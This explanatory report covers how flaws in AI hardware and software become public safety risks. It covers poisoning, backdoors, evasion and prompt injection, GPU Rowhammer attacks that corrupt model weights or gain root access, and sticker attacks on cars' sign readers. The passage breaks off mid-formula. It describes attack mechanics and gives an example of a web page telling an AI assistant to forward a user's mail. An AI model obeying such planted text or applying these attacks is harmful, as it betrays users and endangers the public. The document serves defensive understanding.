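# Security failures of AI-dependent systems: how flaws in AI hardware and software become public safety risks

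## What changes when a safety-critical system depends on AI

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or cut them off from an essential service. Examples include car brakes, hospital equipment and power grids, all of which engineers have run with ordinary software for decades. Many safety-critical systems now also contain AI components. An AI component is a part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from a trained model, and it includes the chips, data files and software that run the model. Examples include the software that reads speed limits from a car's camera and a language model that can change entries in a company's customer database.

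Ordinary control software follows rules that a programmer wrote down, so a tester can compare the program with the rules. A trained model has no such written rules. Its output depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the output fits a large collection of examples. Luca Arnaboldi, a cyber security researcher at the University of Birmingham, says in Green's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?* that someone who cannot write the specification cannot check the output either. Companies often test a model by checking a small sample of its decisions by hand. Arnold and Toner point out in *AI Accidents* (2021) that this may establish acceptable behaviour on average but gives no confidence about extreme cases.

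### Safety and security

An AI component can cause harm with or without an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as the property of not causing unintended harm, even when inputs, goals, training data or working conditions are uncertain, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical model may protect patient data well but still be unsafe because it is biased.

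A defence that catches accidental errors may not stop an attacker. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it on arrival. The checksum detects accidental changes, but Eve can intercept the message, change it and attach a fresh checksum. To guard against this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

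An accident and an attack may create the same hazard, though. Green describes a speck of dust on a lens that makes a car's model read a 30 mph sign as 70, and a sticker on a sign can cause the same sort of error. In Arnaboldi's example, a rock on the road has the same effect on a car whether it got there by accident or an attacker put it there, although nobody can calculate the probability that an attacker will do so.

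A failure rate measured under ordinary conditions is of little use for estimating the risk from attackers. Suppose a car's sign reader fails on one image in a million. If dust and weather cause the failures, engineers can use that rate to estimate how often the reader will fail. But attackers look for an image that fails and then show it to the car every time.

Arnaboldi concludes that companies are wrong to keep a safety team and a security team apart. Lin and colleagues want to keep the two terms distinct, but they too describe traffic in both directions: a hijacked car crashes, and a weak check on inputs gives an attacker something to exploit. The distinction helps investigators find causes and choose remedies. It does not help anyone judge how bad the result will be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now treats the two together when it plans for incidents. NIST's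 *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems alongside harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now writes where it used to write "AI".)

### From the chip to the action

The model's weights sit in the memory of a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), as strings of zeros and ones. If one of these flips without any program changing it, a weight changes, and so does the running model, even though the stored file is intact. Each camera image reaches the chip as input data, a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The chip combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, and outputs a score for each kind of sign the model can recognise. Ordinary software takes the sign with the highest score, say a 70 limit, and passes it to the speed controller, which accelerates the car. In a bank or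 an online shop, the last step would be a payment or a changed record.

An outsider may be able to interfere at any of these points, or earlier, while the developer is training the model. All these points together form the system's attack surface. The standard taxonomy of attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

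The earliest attack is poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the model through its training data or training process, so that its weights are wrong before anyone uses it. An early case, from 2008, targeted a spam filter, which learns from the mail that spammers send.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For instance, doctored training pictures might teach a sign reader to read any stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. The model would pass ordinary tests because the testers do not know about the yellow square. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks on predictive models that require control over both the training data and the inputs the model later receives. Someone who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor.

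An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing the model's weights. ID.me, a service that checks identities for US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some of them by people in masks. Recent attack methods need only the ability to submit inputs and read the model's answers, and they typically find a change that works in fewer than 1,000 queries.

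Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and the material they process through the same channel. A model may wrongly follow an instruction that it encounters in text, speech or an image during a task. For example, a web page could contain an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the user's mail, and an assistant asked to summarise the page might do it. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the manipulative text.

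Known attacks outside the laboratory tend to be cruder than those in research papers. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the academic literature. However, the sample excludes any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have marked it as uncertain.

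The taxonomy also deliberately excludes accidental flaws and conventional cyberattacks on the computers around a model. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) classes a weakness as an AI weakness if it exists only because of the model, and as an ordinary software weakness otherwise. Attackers can use whichever kind is easier to exploit. Green reports that contestants at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking competition broke into a Tesla control unit in under 30 seconds.

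On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy. The draft concentrates on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, often without approval of each step. Comments close on December 18, and the March 2025 edition remains the final version until NIST finishes the new one.

### How dependence enlarges a flaw

A wrong answer does little harm if nobody relies on the model that gave it. Dependence increases the harm in five ways, most of which Arnold and Toner discussed in a 2021 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. They used invented scenarios, many of which start from real incidents. The scenarios are useful for explaining a mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

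An AI model's errors look like its normal output, so they are hard to notice. When ordinary software crashes, a frozen screen or an alarm alerts someone. But if a model misreads a 30 speed limit sign as 70, it outputs the 70 in the usual format, and the speed controller cannot detect the error unless another source, such as a map, contradicts it. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a windstorm disrupts the sensors at a chemical plant, the control model keeps reporting "safe", and the operators leave the vents open while a cloud of chlorine forms. People are also less likely to intervene when a model has a good record. In another scenario, dispatchers watch a model send ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens, but do not step in because its odd decisions had always turned out well.

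The faster an AI system acts, the less time people have to notice a mistake. Arnold and Toner imagine an engineer who accidentally puts simulated figures showing a huge surplus of electricity into a public data feed. The mistake lasts a few seconds, but by then a utility's model has begun shutting down several major power plants, too quickly for even a watchful supervisor to prevent a regional blackout.

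Connecting an AI system directly to machines or money creates a danger of its own, because there is less time to catch an error when no person reads the output before it takes effect. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with partners from six other countries, covers AI connected to operational technology, the computers that run physical processes, including essential public services. It warns that models may drift over time, so that they no longer match the process they describe, and that AI may bypass established safety procedures. Developers create a similar connection when they give a language model a browser or a command line. A mistake that would only mislead a reader in a chat window may delete a file when the model issues it as a command.

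A fallback is whatever takes over when the AI component fails, such as a person, a simpler controller or a safe stop. Depending on the AI tends to weaken the fallback. In Arnold and Toner's shipping scenario, a crew member normally keeps watch as an extra precaution. The ship's vision system is so effective that captains start to skip the watch from time to time, though nobody decides to abolish it. One foggy night the system raises no alarm, and a tanker tears its hull open on floating debris. An organisation can also lose its manual controls and the staff who knew the old procedure, and it cannot replace either quickly. Arnaboldi argues that designers should assume from the start that software will break and attacks will succeed, and ask how the service will continue when that happens.

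The remaining danger is that identical copies share the same flaws. A company with a good model installs it everywhere, and if every car in a fleet uses the same image recogniser, a flaw in it could make any of them crash. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many copies or backups fail together. The formal definition in Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, adds that the parts fail in the same manner. A related entry, Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), warns that such failures make redundancy less effective, so a second copy of the same model is a poor backup for the first. The concern predates AI components. NRC's *Item C-13*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of safety issues, first covered identical components in identical conditions and later included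 plants that use the same sensors for both control and protection.

Economists and computer scientists study a milder form of this called algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models employers and lenders who all screen applicants with one algorithm. It proves that the group's decisions can get worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what any single member used before, and even without an unexpected shock. Different evaluators make different mistakes, and the shared algorithm removes that variety. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that even systems that are not exact copies often fail the same people when they share training data. This research concerns loans and jobs, so it supports the point about vehicles only by analogy. The evidence about attackers is more direct. Vassilev and colleagues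 describe attackers who build an evasion attack on a substitute model and then use it successfully on the real target.

Using a variety of models may not require sacrificing much accuracy. According to the survey of earlier work in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

Identical copies fail together only when they share a trigger, such as a faulty update, a lost connection or a situation that all of them meet in the same hour. A dirty lens on one car does not affect the others.

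### A thousand vehicles

If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping on a given day, and the causes are independent, such as flat tyres or dirty lenses, then on average one vehicle stops per day. No vehicles stop on about 37 per cent of days, exactly one stops on another 37 per cent, and four or more stop on about 2 per cent, so one or two tow trucks are enough.

If all 1,000 vehicles instead share one fault with the same odds, for example in a server they all need, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, about once every two years and nine months, the whole fleet stops. The average is still one vehicle per day, but the tow trucks go unused for years and then there are far too few of them.

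Most real fleets, including the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan, have some risk of each kind. The right-hand column below shows a fleet in which the shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each vehicle's risk.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault | One tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which none stops | 37% | 99.9% | 41% |
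| Ten or more stop on the same day | once in about 25,000 years | once in 1,000 days | once in about 27 years |

With *n* vehicles, each with a daily chance *p* of stopping, the average number stopped per day is *np*, whatever the causes. The variance, which measures how far single days stray from that average, is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *ρ* is the correlation between any two vehicles. This correlation is 0 if they stop independently and 1 if they always stop together. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 1 vehicle for the independent fleet and about 32 for the fleet with one shared fault. In the mixed fleet, *ρ* is only 0.1, but the standard deviation is about 10 because the formula multiplies *ρ* by *n* − 1, which is 999.

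A trial period can hide all of this. The fleet with the single shared fault has a 69 per cent chance of running for a year without a stoppage, and a city that compared the fleets on that record would probably choose it as the more reliable one.

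## Memory errors in AI chips: the GPU Rowhammer experiments

A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, without any program writing the change, and it can alter the weights of a running model. Some flips happen by accident, but since 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto have also caused them deliberately in NVIDIA GPUs, using a technique called Rowhammer. They attacked only cards they owned or had rented, and their results do not document any harm to the public. Accidental errors, by contrast, regularly interrupt work in data centres.

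### How reading one row disturbs its neighbours

DRAM, the usual type of memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. To read anything in a row, the chip must activate the whole row, and each activation makes the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. Normally the next refresh restores the lost charge. But if a program activates one row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row may lose enough charge to change its value. The program never writes to that neighbouring row, so restrictions on where programs may write don't prevent the change.

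Rowhammer attacks have worked on the memory of ordinary processors for over a decade, and they have become easier. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements in which the number of row activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in an older generation of memory to about 10,000 in the next. To prevent these flips, manufacturers added a tracker to the memory chip that detects frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers fill it with decoys.

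GPUs looked like a poor target for Rowhammer. Their memory takes about 300 nanoseconds to respond to a request, roughly four times as long as an ordinary processor's, and refreshes at least as often. NVIDIA also hides where data is physically stored, and nobody outside the industry knew what defences the memory contained. A single stream of requests can activate memory rows about 100,000 times in 32 milliseconds. If the attacker has to spread those activations over 20 rows, most of them decoys, each row gets only 5,000, which is fewer than the 10,000 or more needed to flip a bit in modern memory.

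However, GPUs can handle many requests in parallel, and the Toronto researchers used this to reach about 393,000 activations per refresh period, or about 16,000 for each of 24 rows. This was barely enough for the attack to work, since the weakest cell they found flipped at about 12,300 activations and several others needed 15,000 to 16,000.

### Eight flips on one card

The researchers tested a workstation card (the RTX A6000), a data-centre card (the A100) and a laptop card (the RTX 3080). Memory is divided into blocks called banks, and they hammered four banks on each card for 30 hours per bank. The A6000 produced eight bit flips and the other two produced none. Four banks make up about 1 per cent of an A6000's memory, so a whole card might have several hundred weak cells if the other banks are similar.

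The experiments found no bit flips on the A100 or the RTX 3080, but the reason is unclear. Their memory may be less vulnerable to Rowhammer, or its defences may have stopped the access patterns tested. The A100's memory also corrects single-bit errors inside the chip, which could have hidden flips that did occur.

Lin and colleagues attacked image-recognition models on the A6000 to show that a bit flip could matter. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card. The attacker found a weak cell in its own share of the memory and then released that piece, which the memory manager assigned to the next program that asked for space. In the test, that program was the victim's model, and the attacker hammered the row beside the weak cell.

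One bit flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image model, from 80.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is what random guessing would score on a test with 1,000 categories. The other four models started between 57 and 77 per cent and fell to about the same level.

The damage depends on which bit flips. These models stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign *s*, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*. The value of an ordinary weight is

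(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent field of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of 0, which gives 2^(−1). Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight to about 0.5005.

Nearly all the weights in a typical model lie between −2 and 2, where the top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit normally multiplies the weight by 65,536. A layer of the model multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so one term that is tens of thousands of times too large far outweighs the others, and the next layer receives a meaningless number.

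The results depended partly on luck. The researchers tried four of their eight flips on the models. Two landed on the top exponent bit and ruined every model, while the other two landed in the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The published figures are also the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, although eight attempts were enough on average to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. None of the flips hit the critical bit in models that store weights in 32 bits. A model that suddenly gets everything wrong is also easy to catch if someone regularly checks it against a few images with known answers.

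### GPUBreach: from one flip to the whole machine

The same group's next attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), could do damage that is harder to notice. It targets page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can alter them. The attacker flips a bit in its own page table so that an entry points to a different location, and arranges for another of its page tables to be there. It can then edit that table to read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

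The researchers hammered six memory banks of an A6000 GPU and found 34 bit flips, nine of them in usable positions. Finding each usable flip took about three hours, but the attack then took only 17 seconds on average. They stole secret encryption keys from another program in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

The researchers also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's standard mathematics library while it was in GPU memory. This cut the accuracy of all five image models to about 0.1 per cent but changed their running times by less than 7 per cent. The attack did not alter the models' weights, so an operator who checked them for tampering would have found none.

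Finally, the researchers took over the host computer, which contains the GPU. NVIDIA's driver, the software the host uses to control the card, accepted certain messages from the GPU without checking them. By forging these messages, the researchers gained root access, which is full administrative control. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was switched on. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already learned some protected addresses by other known methods.

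The Hacker News (2026) reported GPUBreach and two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in April. All three stopped working once the owner turned on error-correcting memory, but many owners had not done so. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out vulnerable types of card with error correction off by default.

### What error correction repairs

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits beside the data. NVIDIA doesn't publish its ECC design, but the Toronto group inferred that these cards keep one check byte for every 16 bytes. The check bits make most patterns of zeros and ones invalid. In a standard code of this type, any two valid patterns differ in at least four places.

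After one flip, the stored pattern is one bit away from the original and at least three bits from any other valid pattern, so the hardware can restore the original. After two flips, another valid pattern may be just as close as the original, so the hardware detects an error but cannot tell what the data was. After three flips, the stored pattern may be only one bit away from a valid pattern that is wrong, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit to match it and passes the result on as good data.

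Error correction therefore fails only when several flips fall in the same 16-byte block. If eight flips are scattered at random over four banks, the chance that any two share a block is about one in a million. But the expected number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that causes thousands of times more flips produces millions of times more pairs.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced that many. Earlier GPU attacks accessed each decoy row as often as the damaging row. The new attack accessed the damaging row 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had, while still using decoys to keep the tracker occupied. The counts below were measured with error correction switched off.

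| Attack | Card | Banks tested | Flips found | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 6 | 34 | 45 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 4 | 57,247 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 4 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 4 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 4 | 18,192 | 72,768 |

The researchers describe this as 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks. Both figures come from comparing the A5000, the weakest card they tested, with earlier results on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 150-fold over GDDRHammer, the best earlier attack, and about 7,000-fold over GPUHammer. With error correction off, the time needed to take over an A6000 machine fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

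Across the four cards, 387 blocks contained two flips and two blocks contained three. The A5000 had 306 of the blocks with two flips and both of the blocks with three. If its flips had been spread at random, about 265 blocks would have contained two, so the large number of flips on the card explains most of the 306.

All of those counts were taken with error correction off, so they show the errors it would have had to handle. The researchers then switched it on and hammered four banks of the A6000 again. They recorded 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, roughly one for each hour of hammering, and one triple flip that it silently "corrected" into wrong data. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the attack succeeding on all four cards with error correction on, but the researchers ran that test only on the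 A6000. The other three cards were rented, and the cloud provider did not let customers turn error correction on.

Each unrepairable error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. Lin and colleagues estimate that a continuous attack would keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, their A6000 also ran out of spare rows in one memory bank and flagged itself as defective.

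The researchers also obtained root access with error correction on. After detecting a double flip, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places the attack could use. This method needed the IOMMU to be off, which is common on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. With the IOMMU on, the researchers succeeded by using the one triple flip they had found. Preparation took four days, and the attack on the card's memory took less than two minutes. Error correction on this card can fail against an attacker, but the most serious result depends on one flip pattern in one card, and it isn't known how many other A6000s have a similar pattern.

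### NVIDIA's advice

In a notice of July 9, 2025, quoted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, NVIDIA said the first attack had succeeded on an A6000 without system-level ECC and advised customers to turn that protection on. Newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chip use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The advice was sound against the attacks known at the time, but the GPUHammer researchers found that turning on ECC slowed AI workloads on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent and reduced the available memory by about 6 per cent.

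The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on April 29, 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance in August. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the guidance for its members. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but combined with IOMMU isolation rather than as a complete defence. It also tells operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update alone does not solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

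Lin and colleagues found that the monitoring counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that a triple bit flip does not trigger replacement of the faulty row. They would prefer stronger error correction or memory that counts each row's activations, but both require new hardware.

According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA told customers that the same access patterns had caused no bit flips in two other types of graphics memory, GDDR6X and HBM2e. The researchers also found no flips on several newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. That finding covers only the patterns they tried, and two years ago nobody had flipped a bit this way on an A6000 either.

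### Who shares a GPU with strangers

All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the target's GPU. Sending a picture to an image recogniser or a question to a chatbot is not enough.

Cloud services that divide a card's time between customers give an attacker the easiest access. Customers' programs take turns running for a fraction of a second, and data can stay in memory between turns. If error correction is off, one customer may be able to corrupt another's model. If it is on, the attack is more likely to cause a crash. The tested cards cannot confine an unrepairable error to the program that caused it, so every customer on the card loses their work. An outage could be serious for a hospital or emergency service that relied on a model there, even if the model's weights were unchanged.

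Some ways of sharing a GPU are safer. NVIDIA's server cards can split their memory into physically separate partitions, so an attacker's rows cannot lie beside a victim's. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode gives a customer the entire GPU. Both block the tampering shown in GPUHammer, but GPUBreach does not establish whether its attack works on partitioned cards.

Not sharing a GPU protects its user from other users' programs, but the root attacks still work if that user runs a malicious program. The Next Web argues that AI developers constantly risk doing this, because they download models and software packages from strangers and let AI agents run code. This is a fair concern for a workstation that holds valuable data, but a malicious program there often has simpler ways to do harm, and the owner can reduce the risk by not running untrusted code on it.

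A car's driving computer normally runs only software that the manufacturer installed, and the same is true of most surgical equipment and factory robots. An attacker would first have to break into the machine, and could then probably interfere with the brakes or motors without flipping any bits. A design that runs downloaded apps and driving functions on the same chip would be an exception. None of the three Toronto papers tested a car's computer.

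In *GPUThor*, a post for the security company Kaspersky that shares its title with the paper, Root (2026) calls the attack partially effective and this type of attack largely theoretical. "Theoretical" reasonably describes the present danger to the public, although it understates the method, which gave researchers root access on a real machine. The most likely victims are companies whose models run on shared workstation-class cards, and the people who depend on those companies' services. The researchers planned to publish their attack code on November 15, 2026, which would make it easier for defenders to test their own cards and for attackers to copy the method.

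### Silent corruption without an attacker

Chips also produce wrong results when nobody is attacking them. In *silent data corruption*, a hardware fault makes a processor give an incorrect result without warning. Error-correcting memory does little to help when the fault is in the circuits that do arithmetic. If a faulty circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory will store and preserve the 7.

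Some chips leave the factory with defects that tests miss, and others develop faults with heat and heavy use. A Google paper, summarised in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Severity Of Test Escapes And SDCs Caused By Them (Google)*, reports that the number of defective chips passing manufacturing tests is at least ten times the industry's target. Meta (2025) estimates that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, whereas the industry had reduced the rate of bit flips from cosmic rays and similar disturbances to one in a million. In one of Meta's cases, a single wrong computation caused a processing job to lose rows of data.

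Training a large model exposes these defects because it keeps thousands of GPUs under heavy load for weeks. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). These were 1.4 per cent of all unexpected GPU interruptions in the run, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also reports that Google encountered silent corruption every week or two while training its Gemini models.

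Meta's figures come to one interruption per 144,000 days of GPU time. At that rate, a single GPU would have one interruption in almost 400 years, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every day and a half. The true rate of corruption is probably higher, because Meta could count only the cases that caused an interruption and that its engineers traced.

The worrying errors are silent ones, which do not interrupt training. GPUs in a training cluster constantly exchange results, so an error in one can spread to the whole run. Later training may correct a small error. Otherwise, the error may leave the finished model slightly worse, and every copy will have the same defect. The operators' figures cover lost computing time and damaged data, and do not show that silent corruption has injured anyone.

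The faulty chip is also hard to find. Engineers usually run standard stress tests on all the GPUs in a cluster and remove those that fail. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues examined this practice at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, using 23 defective GPUs from its working fleet. In their experience, the standard tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs, so a chip that has already corrupted one training run can pass them and go back into service.

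## Altered road signs and the cars that read them

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and a trained model that reads road signs from its images. Some cars only show the result as a dashboard symbol, while in others it also changes how the car drives. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. Here it requires only an object in the camera's view, such as a sticker on a sign or a poster beside the road, whereas corrupting a GPU's memory requires running a program on the GPU.

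Researchers have fooled sign-reading models with such objects since 2017, mostly in tests of the model on its own. In tests on production cars, most attempts to hide a real sign failed, but a recent method of faking a sign worked almost every time.

### The sticker experiments

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attached black and white stickers to a real stop sign. A model labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. The stickers imitated graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore. The researchers had searched for a single pattern that would work from many distances and angles and that an ordinary printer could reproduce.

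The paper appeared at a computer vision conference in 2018, but the press had already reported on the research. In September 2017, Fortune ran the headline "Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars".

The car in the test only carried the camera, though, and was not self-driving. The researchers knew the model's weights because they had built it themselves, and they cropped each frame to the sign before feeding it to the model.

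Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected to the cropping within months, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A *classifier* labels a picture of a single object, but a car needs a *detector*, which finds the objects in a whole street scene and then labels them. They ran two standard detectors on the stickered signs, and both found them about as well as ordinary stop signs. Detectors never frame a sign exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting and changing size inside the frame, which may spoil its effect. They concluded that there was no evidence of any physical pattern that could fool a detector.

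That conclusion held for about two months, until December 2017, when Lu, Sibai and Fabry published such a pattern themselves and Eykholt's group extended its attack to a detector called YOLO. But the objection also applies to the step from a detector to a whole car, because the detector is only one part of the car.

### Why a small change can be enough

The model outputs the kind of sign with the highest score, so the *decision boundary* between two kinds is the set of images for which their scores are equal. An attacker only has to move an image across that boundary to change the output, and the altered image doesn't have to look like the other sign to a person.

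Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that "stop" leads "speed limit" by 20 points, and that changing any one number by 0.01 raises or lowers the lead by 0.01 points. If an attacker changes every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the lead, the lead falls by 30.72 points and the output becomes "speed limit", though a person would hardly see the difference in the image.

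Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the lead by 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55 points, far too little to matter. This is why a model can cope with rain and camera noise, and pass ordinary tests, but still fail against someone who calculates which way to change each number.

The same arithmetic applies to a sticker, but it changes fewer pixels. If the sticker covers a tenth of the image, it has to change each pixel value there by about 0.1 instead of 0.01 to have the same effect. Real models are more complicated, but they respond roughly this way to small changes.

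Lu and colleagues picture the errors as "bubbles" of wrong labels among ordinary images. The bubbles take up so little space that tests rarely hit one, yet almost every image has one nearby. Still, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that some errors are harder to cause than others. The hardest it tried was getting a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign, probably because the two look so different.

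The attacker needs a model to calculate the harmful direction. Car makers keep their models secret, so the attacker uses a public one and hopes that the car's model has a similar decision boundary.

### Thirty tests on four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, examines whether that hope is justified. Earlier researchers had each tested at most one commercial vehicle.

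The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which cars they used, but the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They chose the three published attacks that had already hidden real signs from AI models other than the one used to design the attack: the sticker attack by Eykholt's group, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. They designed each attack on two substitute AI models, which gave six patterns for each type of sign.

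The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each pattern, a researcher drove past the altered sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign is before the car reaches it. The cars show a new speed limit only as they pass the sign, since the limit does not apply earlier.

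| Car and sign | Patterns tested | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 3, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |

Two patterns, one from the sticker attack and one from the 2019 attack, hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. When the original researchers tried their attacks on unfamiliar models, the average was 51.6 per cent. Neither of the two successful attacks worked on Car 1's stop sign reader, or even on Car 2's speed limit reader. The 2022 attack failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle.

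Poor copies of the attacks probably did not cause these failures. The original code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks with advice from their inventors. On the original test models, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the published versions and the third performed better.

A single zero in the table is weak evidence because it rests on only three runs, and an attack that works 60 per cent of the time would still fail all three about one time in 16. But together the zeros represent 84 runs without a success. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, and the researchers tested one model from each of four.

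### Cars that keep a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks failed partly because of a design they call *spatial memorization*. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past that position, however long that takes.

To test for this, the researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. In every run, cars 2, 3 and 4 responded as though the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, usually retains an object for less than three seconds.

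If a car stores a sign after one brief detection, an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to fool the model throughout the approach. Faking a sign is much easier because one false detection is enough.

Memory cannot explain all the results. Car 1 did not store signs, but it resisted all six patterns. Car 2 did store them, and it was the only car that missed a sign. Wang and colleagues call the design "one potential major factor", and they could not inspect the cars' software to look for others. Map data did not help the cars resist the patterns, because no map would include temporary signs on a roof. Most cars may also lack that protection on the road, since the researchers found no evidence of any source besides the camera for 12 of the 13 brands that offer sign reading.

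### From single frames to a whole pass

Researchers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works. Wang and colleagues propose two measures for a car with a memory instead. Suppose a car can detect a sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v*, and needs a glimpse of length *t* to store the sign. It then has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to store it. Divide the approach into *n* equal stretches, and let *f*₁ to *fₙ* be the share of frames in each stretch in which the attack works. The chances of success for the whole pass are

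hiding: (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₙ*)^(*m*/*n*)

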